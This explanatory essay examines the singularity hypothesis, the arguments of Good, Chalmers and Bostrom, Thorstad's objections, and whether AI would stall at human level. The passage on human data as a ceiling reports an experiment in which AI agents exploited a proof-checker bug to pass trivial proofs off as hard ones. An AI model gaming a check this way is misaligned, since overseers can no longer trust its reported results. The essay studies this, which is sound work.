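# The singularity hypothesis and whether AI would stay at human level

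## What the singularity hypothesis claims, and what human-level AI means

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve itself will quickly become far more intelligent than humans, and that a fundamental break in history will follow. The modern form of the idea is about sixty years old. Its defenders include philosophers and several founding figures of AI research, but it also has serious critics in philosophy.

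Much of the dispute is about whether an AI that matched humans would stay at that level. If it would, people can expect to live for a long time alongside machines of roughly their own ability, and can make rules suited to them. If the singularity hypothesis is right, human-level AI is a brief stage, and rules written for it will soon apply to AI that is more capable than humans.

### Good's argument

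The classic version comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

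The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reads Good's argument as implicitly assuming that the design step repeats, with each AI building a successor that is more capable at AI research than itself.

Good's argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses everybody, so a separate argument is needed for how AI would get from human level to that point. Good gave one in reply to the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine merely as intelligent as a man. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor buy, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". He had no data for this guess. He also didn't specify how much better each machine's successor would be, or how long it would take to design. If a machine took ten years to design a successor that was one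 percent better, all of Good's premises would still be true.

Before Good, Turing (1951) expected in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that they would at some stage take control. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", later wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

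### Three claims in one

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis but gives one of the more careful statements of it. He says its advocates believe that AI will raise its own general intelligence by improving itself, that this intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that the growth will end in a discontinuity in human history. A person can accept one of these claims and doubt the next.

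Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI again. Ord uses the term very inclusively. It covers an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, cases where humans still do nearly all the work, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition, the process is already under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI company Anthropic's own figures, which show the AI-written share of its approved code rising from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The paper still describes the AI progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

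Self-improvement can continue indefinitely and still produce little total gain. Suppose an AI builds a successor that is 10 percent more capable, that successor builds one that is 5 percent more capable than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving with each generation. Every generation improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the original AI.

An intelligence explosion needs more than this. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Thorstad emphasizes the word "sustained", using world population as his example. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times faster than exponentially. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued growth of this kind made the population infinite by 2026. The United Nations'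 2019 projections instead showed it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population growth did accelerate for a time, but the acceleration didn't last. Similarly, a few years of accelerating AI progress would not by themselves establish the hypothesis.

The last part of the hypothesis is the break in history. The advocates whom Thorstad surveys imagine a machine two or three orders of magnitude above the human level or, in David Chalmers's comparison, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a machine might upload human minds into computers, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant. But Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for an explosion now, concede that even generally superhuman AI may not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. In that case, hospitals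 and factories would still take decades to change even as AI capabilities grew explosively.

(Mathematicians use "singularity" for something else, a point at which a quantity in an equation runs off to infinity. Nobody has to believe in that to believe the historical claim.)

### Which humans, which tasks, at what price

Human-level AI, or AI at human parity, is AI that performs about as well as a capable human across most intellectual tasks, though it is hard to test whether a system meets this definition.

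Researchers disagree about whom an AI must match to count as human-level. Many use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual as the standard, and expressly not the combined knowledge of all such individuals. Morris and colleagues, whose scale *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, reserve the label "expert" for systems at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults. An AI could meet the first of these standards years before it reached the expert level, and people could announce "human level" both times.

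The choice of test matters as much. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that specialists average about 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while leading models score 85 to 88 percent. They add that models which beat humans on academic tests can still do worse than humans on more realistic tasks. They want to replace the single human average with a scale based on how many people in the world could do a given task. If each level stands for a factor of ten, the lowest level covers tasks that more than 10 percent of people can do, the next covers tasks that 1 to 10 percent can do, and so on. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so the team had a language model extrapolate from school and cognitive tests, which makes the exact levels uncertain. Wherever the levels fall, human ability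 varies widely enough that an AI can be better than the typical person and worse than the best.

It is also unclear how many fields an AI must match humans in to count as human-level. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. The tasks were mostly software and research work, and METR (2026) warned in a note on the measure's limits that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic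 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current models' abilities as "jagged", with strong reading, writing and mathematics but poor long-term memory.

Human abilities are jagged as well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people adapt superbly to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution and badly to most others, such as chess, so we flatter ourselves by calling human intelligence "general". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and treats "human-level intelligence" as a sociological comparison with no definite content, because there is no agreed set of tasks or way of adding up abilities. This is probably too strict for practical purposes, since an employer can find out, without a theory of general intelligence,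 whether an AI does the work of a competent bookkeeper.

But jaggedness complicates the question of whether AI would stay at human level, because there may never be an AI that matches humans in every field without surpassing them in some. If an AI starts out stronger in some fields than in others and improves in all of them, it will be well past humans in its strongest field by the time it reaches human level in its weakest.

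The effect of human-level AI also depends on its price. An AI that did a researcher's job equally well for a hundred times the salary would have reached parity in quality but changed very little. At a low price, the effect is enormous even if no single AI is better than a person. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does expert-level AI research at running costs like those of today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accordingly defines parity as the point where AI systems can collectively do almost all the research-relevant cognitive work that humans can. Such a workforce might get through far more research than any human institution, even if all its members were only human-level.

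Superintelligence, the level above all of these, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual fields, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. It requires a larger margin than Morris and colleagues' top level, which, as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) quotes it, requires only "outperforming 100% of humans" on a wide range of non-physical tasks, even if narrowly. Vinge also distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs very fast from a mind of higher quality, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight.

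### System, lineage and frontier

Whether AI would stay at human level also depends on whether "AI" means a system, a lineage or the frontier. A system is one trained model. Its abilities depend mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training, which don't change unless someone trains the model further. A lineage is the series of models descended from a system. The frontier is the best AI that exists at a given time, whoever built it.

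The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) illustrates the difference. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of general capability. Models rate higher on this scale for doing well on harder tests. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet will not rise to 150 simply because time passes. Different companies made the two models, so the 20-point gap does not measure progress within a single line of models.

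The index has no mark for human level, and Epoch AI itself says that an ECI value on its own is an abstract number. A one-point gain also may not mean the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI points to IQ points, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130.

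A human-level system with fixed weights would stay at roughly human level, although better tools and surrounding software could still improve its performance. Its lineage would stay there only if nobody, human or AI, built a better successor. The frontier would stay there only if every developer with the means to advance it stopped or reached a limit. Good's argument is about lineages, since he imagines ultraintelligent machines designing all the later machines, which doesn't require any single machine to change. An AI that rewrote its own weights would make the distinction between system and lineage less clear, and the simplest solution is to count each rewritten version as a new system. The distinction matters for legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, because a status granted to one system could still suit that system long after it had stopped suiting its successors.

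### Passing human level, and passing it quickly

Whether AI will pass human level and how fast it will do so are different questions that call for different evidence, though people often argue about them as if they were one. Whether AI passes human level depends on whether anything about that level would stop it from improving further. The speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long each takes.

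Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the growth rates that the hypothesis assumes. He calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Both figures assume a unit of intelligence, which nobody has. At either rate, an AI that started at human level would pass it almost at once, but growth of 2 percent a year would not be an explosion. Nick Bostrom, one of the hypothesis's best-known defenders, calls a takeoff "fast" if it happens within minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years.

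An intelligence explosion could also begin before AI reaches human level overall. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work they know best. AI might then be improving itself very quickly while still worse than people at much else. By the time it reached human level in those remaining fields, it would be improving far faster than AI does today, so it would stay at that level for less time.

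## Why human level need not be where AI stops

AI could also pass human level without a feedback loop if people kept improving it. The formal model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates ordinary progress, which comes from researchers, money and computing power, from the boost that AI gives to AI research. With the boost set to zero, progress continues, and more money or more researchers still speed it up. As an illustration, Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to the limit of what the current style of research could achieve, and superintelligence at 80 percent. If AI gives no help and progress gets harder at the rate he assumes, superintelligence takes four times as long to arrive as human-level AI. He picked these values for convenience, so the ratio isn't a forecast, but it does show that AI might pass human level and then take a long time to get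 far beyond it.

AI would stay at human level only if something stopped it at exactly that point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study from the AI company Google DeepMind, considers this unlikely, at least if one counts what many AIs can do together. Part of its argument is theoretical and uses a measure of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the study's co-authors. The measure is an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. It is continuous, and human level is not a special point on it. At the top is an ideal agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but the amount that crude versions need rises so steeply that nobody could use them. The theory therefore allows for intelligence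 far above human level but doesn't show that it can be reached in practice.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, large groups of AIs working together, and AI that improves AI. Only the last requires a self-improvement loop. They set an unusually high bar for superintelligence. A system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI could fall well short of that and still be better than any individual human at nearly everything.

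### Copies, speed and money

Much of the case for AI passing human level rests on the fact that AI is software. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next one has to start from scratch. But anyone who has an AI's weights can copy everything it has learned, and can pause a copy, restart it or keep a backup. An AI also works faster on faster chips. It can process several books in seconds, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Copies can pool their experience, so that what one learns can be used to train the rest. As Genewein and colleagues point out, all these advantages grow as computers improve, with no matching improvement in human brains.

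Biology has some advantages too. Brain-like analog hardware could in principle use less energy than digital chips. Neil Lawrence, as reported by Genewein and colleagues, thinks that people form deep, compact models of the world because they communicate so slowly, and that a machine without this restriction may never need to form them. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human abstractions, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

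Ordinary investment adds to the advantages of software. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective" computing power. Ten years of growth at that rate would mean a factor of ten billion, which is hard to believe because spending alone would have to rise almost ten-thousandfold, more than the world economy could pay for. Their more cautious calculation leaves out the growth in spending, and the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work still falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

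These are forecasts of price and quantity, but ability may grow much more slowly. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, a tenfold rise in that power each year produces only one step a year. That would still take AI past human level eventually. Today's models also do better when they use more computation on a question, but the gains level off fairly quickly, and Genewein and colleagues don't expect this method alone to turn a human-level system into a superintelligence.

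They also say there is fairly broad agreement that current AI methods need additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training, even to reach human level. Many researchers are working on these additions, but nobody can predict when a real change of method will come.

### How many researchers one company could run

Suppose that individual AIs did level off at about the ability of a human expert. A company could still run a great many of them, and the estimate of "at least millions" that Chan and colleagues give for one developer comes from a simple division in their supplement. OpenAI alone, they say, has enough computing power for running its models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. (A token is a word or part of a word.) To find out how many tokens make up a researcher's working day, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models generated an average of 5 × 10^5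 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The calculation is then:

10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million. The number of tokens per researcher-day could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems, which could easily be false. The benchmark figure is what it took to run current models on the tasks, whether or not their work matched an expert's, and a better AI might need a larger model or much more thinking. If a day of expert-level work cost a hundred times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers. At a thousand times the cost, it would fall to 20,000, still about twice the combined staff of all the frontier AI companies, by the rough count in Epoch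 AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*.

Chan and colleagues took their method from that analysis, which Epoch AI published in October 2025. Its estimate was lower, with a median of 7 million workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI combined two ways of measuring a human working day in tokens. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for work that would take a person eight hours, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI also mentions an older approach that divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's. That gives only about 100,000 workers, roughly one-seventieth of Epoch AI's median.

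Epoch AI says the count applies only to tasks AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Most of the computing power also serves customers at present, and a company would have to turn them away to use all of it for research.

Twenty million researchers would not make twenty thousand times as much progress as a thousand. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but making the same discovery twice is nearly worthless. Copies of one model may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work, since human groups get much of their strength from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical AIs can also gain strength from working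 as a group. Chan and colleagues add that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, no matter how many there are. Adding researchers would therefore help most with problems that can be split into many separate parts.

### How long AI has taken to cross the human range

In several particular tasks AI has already gone from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, has measured how long this took. Chess took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program of 1957 played at around 800 points on the Elo scale, which is a beginner's rating, though the sources for this are poor. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. (Deep Blue's famous victory over Kasparov came in 1997,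 but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall.)

Chess programs kept improving about as fast after they passed the human champion. The best program's rating rose by about 47 points a year after 2006, reaching 3558 by July 2020, compared with about 43 points a year over the previous half-century. Ratings from such different periods are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign of a barrier at human level.

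AI took more than thirty years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from beginner to the best player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, and dates superhuman play to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. AI crossed the human range in only three years on ImageNet, an image recognition test that uses a large collection of labelled pictures. A system was counted as right if the correct label was among its five guesses. In 2012 the best system had an error rate of 15.3 percent, which was lower than the typical untrained person's, and in 2015 another reached 4.5 percent, slightly better than a trained person's 5.1 percent. But the human comparison in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) is based on only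 seven people, five of whom were the researchers and their friends.

AI has spent between three years and half a century within the human range, depending on the task. In chess, crossing that range occupied programmers for most of their careers. This counts against expecting human-level AI to be brief simply because the differences between people are small.

More recent comparisons cover work closer to what professionals do. Chan and colleagues cite a system from June 2025 that was, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work, and another from April 2026 that improved on people's solutions to one problem in AI safety. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6, released in September 2026, fails some of the company's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

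These records show that human performance was not a natural limit on the tasks where people measured it carefully, but they don't show that any AI has passed human level in general. A chess program can only play chess, and researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score, which are also the tasks on which AI is easiest to improve. Test scores can also mislead within a single field. Nearly a decade after the ImageNet result, AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed image models in real-world use, despite the models' good scores on standard datasets.

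### Whether human data sets a ceiling

One serious reason to think that general-purpose AI might stay at human level is that language models learn largely by predicting what people have written. A perfect predictor of human writing would write what a person would have written, not something better.

Genewein and colleagues call one version of this worry the abstraction barrier, an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. The worry is that today's models recombine concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models but with only pre-Newtonian science. If they are right, the rapid gains on benchmarks show that AI is mastering what people already know, and progress may slow once it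 reaches the limits of that knowledge.

The thought experiment is a weaker objection than it seems, because no single person of that period could have reached general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries of observation and mathematics. A model's failure would show only that it couldn't replace all that work by thinking, not that it was stuck at the level of one human. And a model that has learned from specialists in every field already has broader knowledge than any individual, even if it never exceeds the best specialist in any field.

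Go provides direct evidence that AI can do without human examples. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 learned only by playing against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated the human champion. Developers now use a related method, reinforcement learning, in mathematics and programming. Chan and colleagues describe how a model attempts a problem itself and learns from whether it succeeds. A correct proof counts as a success even if no human could have found it, so human ability doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can learn.

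The method needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Go has fixed rules and a winner, and software can often check a program or a formal proof, but most fields have nothing comparable. Even an automatic checker can go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others did the same. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no means of stopping it. Training that rewarded those "proofs" would have made the agents better at cheating without improving their mathematics.

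Synthetic data, which is training material that AI generates, has a similar weakness. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. Developers may be able to avoid this by having a model search for better answers than it would normally give, then training its successor on those. But something still has to identify the better answers, and people can't reliably do that for work they don't understand. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and of all the obstacles they list, it is the most plausible barrier near human level in particular. They suggest giving AI open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where results can be tested against reality, but they admit that the feedback would be sparse and slow.

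Slow feedback is a separate constraint. Biology depends on expensive, noisy experiments, and more computing power does not make a chemical reaction in a test tube run faster. This could limit AI progress in such fields to the pace of laboratory work. But human scientists have to wait for the same experiments, so an AI that chose better ones or learned more from each result would still surpass them.

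Most of the other obstacles on the list could stop AI at any level. Money, chips or energy might run out, neural networks might have some deep limitation, or research might become too hard. It would be a coincidence if any of these happened just as AI reached human level. Deliberate restraint is an exception, since people could choose to stop at human level.

### Why there may be no moment of parity

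AI reaches human level at different times in different tasks, although the discussion so far has treated human level as a single threshold. Programs passed the best humans in chess in 2006 but in Go only in 2017. Human performance also changes. AI Impacts suspects that chess programs have raised the highest human chess rating, because top players learn from them. Genewein and colleagues make the same point more generally, so they define human level by what people can do today.

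The way developers train AI is likely to make its abilities more uneven. Reinforcement learning works best where success is quick to check, so AI should improve fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming and more slowly where feedback is late or ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to already be superhuman at many of them.

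Uneven progress in AI might give people more time. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so generally, which would let society respond in stages. But the tasks that still needed people would then slow everything else down, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to increase the pressure to automate those tasks.

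## The philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion and the objections

AI that passes human level through ordinary progress might continue to improve at the ordinary pace. An argument for an intelligence explosion also needs a claim about feedback, that more intelligent AI is better at building its successors, by enough to keep the process going. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's argument into a list of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject.

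### Three premises and their defeaters

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

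Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or forbid it, and AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an explosion.

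Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a "defeater", because that would make his argument nearly empty. If AI+ simply couldn't design anything better than itself, premise 3 would be false. A shortage of resources is a borderline case. If AI research ran out of energy, his conclusion might still be true as stated, but there would be no explosion.

His time limits are also generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so all the premises could be true even if AI took thirty years to get from the average person's level to the best person's. Many advocates expect that stage to be far shorter.

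Chalmers defends premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

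Premise 2 depends on how people produce AI. Chalmers expects them to use an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Not every method is extendible. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't create greater intelligence by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has the same limit, because a more accurate emulation is just a more accurate copy of a human mind. Machine learning seems extendible to Chalmers because people can improve the algorithm or continue the training.

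The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He points out that learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task that no amount of tuning will raise, and that better algorithms have been neither quick nor easy to find. He was writing before today's language models, and this objection has held up poorly, since Genewein and colleagues report a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

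### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 describes the explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ be whoever built it, and δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, AI₂ can build an AI₃ that improves on it by at least δ, and so on, the series will eventually reach AI++.

Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, this takes 49 generations.

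The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink exponentially, in which case the series would approach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that δ is a fixed minimum, so he wasn't describing a series with shrinking steps. This is correct, but it leaves open whether real AI could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue and says he has no knockdown argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

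The series also doesn't specify how long each step takes, so each could take twenty years. To get from "eventually" to "soon after", Chalmers adds a premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. In the extreme case, each generation is twice as fast as the last, so the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. He accepts that physics rules this out.

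Instead of intelligence, a second version of the argument requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as doing science, that improves along with the first. This version makes a weakness easier to see than Good's does, which is that AI could keep getting better at programming without getting much better at anything else. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, partly because an excellent designer that lacked some ability might still be able to design a system that had it.

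Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is weak. He says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still there to be made. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't help much, because Turing's lead over other people in design may not have been small, and his machines couldn't design anything. Thorstad seems right about this, since the thesis needs a series of designers who each make a better designer.

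A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of the argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than anybody alive. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may limit what teaching can achieve. The analogy is imperfect because AI designers don't have to work with a fixed brain. But Good's reasoning applies equally to the superteacher and the ultraintelligent machine, so it isn't enough without evidence about how large the gains would be.

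### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presents the argument as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The equation is true by definition, so the case for an intelligence explosion depends on how the two quantities change.

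Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise as AI gets close to human level, because a promising project attracts people and money. It would rise faster after what he calls the crossover, when, as *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his chapter, explains, much of the effort comes from the AI itself. In his worked example, which Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow from the equation

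dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I)

where I is the AI's intelligence, starting at 1. The bracket is the total design effort, with a constant 1 from people and I from the AI. The other I is there because Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and sets it at 1/I. The constant k has the value at which people working alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months.

If recalcitrance stays constant instead, the AI reaches three times its starting intelligence after 18 months and seven times after three years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI reaches only a little over twice its starting intelligence after 18 months and about three times after three years. In all three cases, progress starts at the same speed and the AI contributes to its own improvement in the same way, so the explosion in Bostrom's example comes entirely from the assumption that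 recalcitrance falls.

Bostrom has five reasons for expecting low recalcitrance around human level, and Thorstad answers each one. One reason is that the first human-level AI might be an emulation of a human brain. Making it would be hard, but programmers could then quickly simplify it to run faster, or emulate more people. Thorstad finds this plausible but answers that the first improvements to any new technology tend to be easy. Bostrom also concedes that the gains from improving emulations may soon diminish.

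Bostrom also thinks that a human-level AI could improve rapidly by absorbing more knowledge, such as the entire Library of Congress, or by running on more and better hardware. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. This isn't entirely fair, since no individual has read it all. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* makes the better objection that an AI that could read that fast would already have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and its developers would already have been using a lot of hardware if it was cheap and helpful. Language models have confirmed this, since they learned from enormous amounts of text while still well below human level. Another commenter defends Bostrom, arguing that an AI that finally matched humans in quality of thought would immediately be superhuman, because it would already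 be ahead in other ways. That is a good reason to expect AI to pass human level quickly, but not to expect it to speed up afterwards.

The other two reasons are that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI might start improving much faster once general reasoning became its main strength and it could apply that reasoning to itself. Both are possible, but Thorstad thinks they only restate the hope behind the hypothesis, and he finds no evidence for either in Bostrom's book.

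To argue that recalcitrance will fall, Bostrom supposes that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. He says this would be broadly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) combined with software advances. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that computers haven't become more intelligent in step with their hardware.

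The first of these answers is weaker than it looks. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one unit, not to double the total. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, and took eighteen times the effort. So the effort per added transistor fell enormously, much as Bostrom assumes. Thorstad's reply has to depend on his other answer, that transistors aren't intelligence.

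### Five doubts about growth

Thorstad gives five general reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for long. He first argues that the hypothesis requires such unusual growth that it starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad also thinks that good ideas get harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He expects AIs doing research to have the same trouble as humans, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

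Bottlenecks and physical limits are two more objections to an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process could be made instantaneous but the rest couldn't be sped up at all, the whole process would become only ten times faster. That would still fit two years of AI progress into about ten weeks, which Chan and colleagues would call an intelligence explosion. Thorstad would not, because his definition requires the acceleration to continue.

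His fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

### What 33 million times more transistors means

Thorstad supports the fifth reason by comparing growth in hardware with growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times more. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. He expects many readers to find that implausible.

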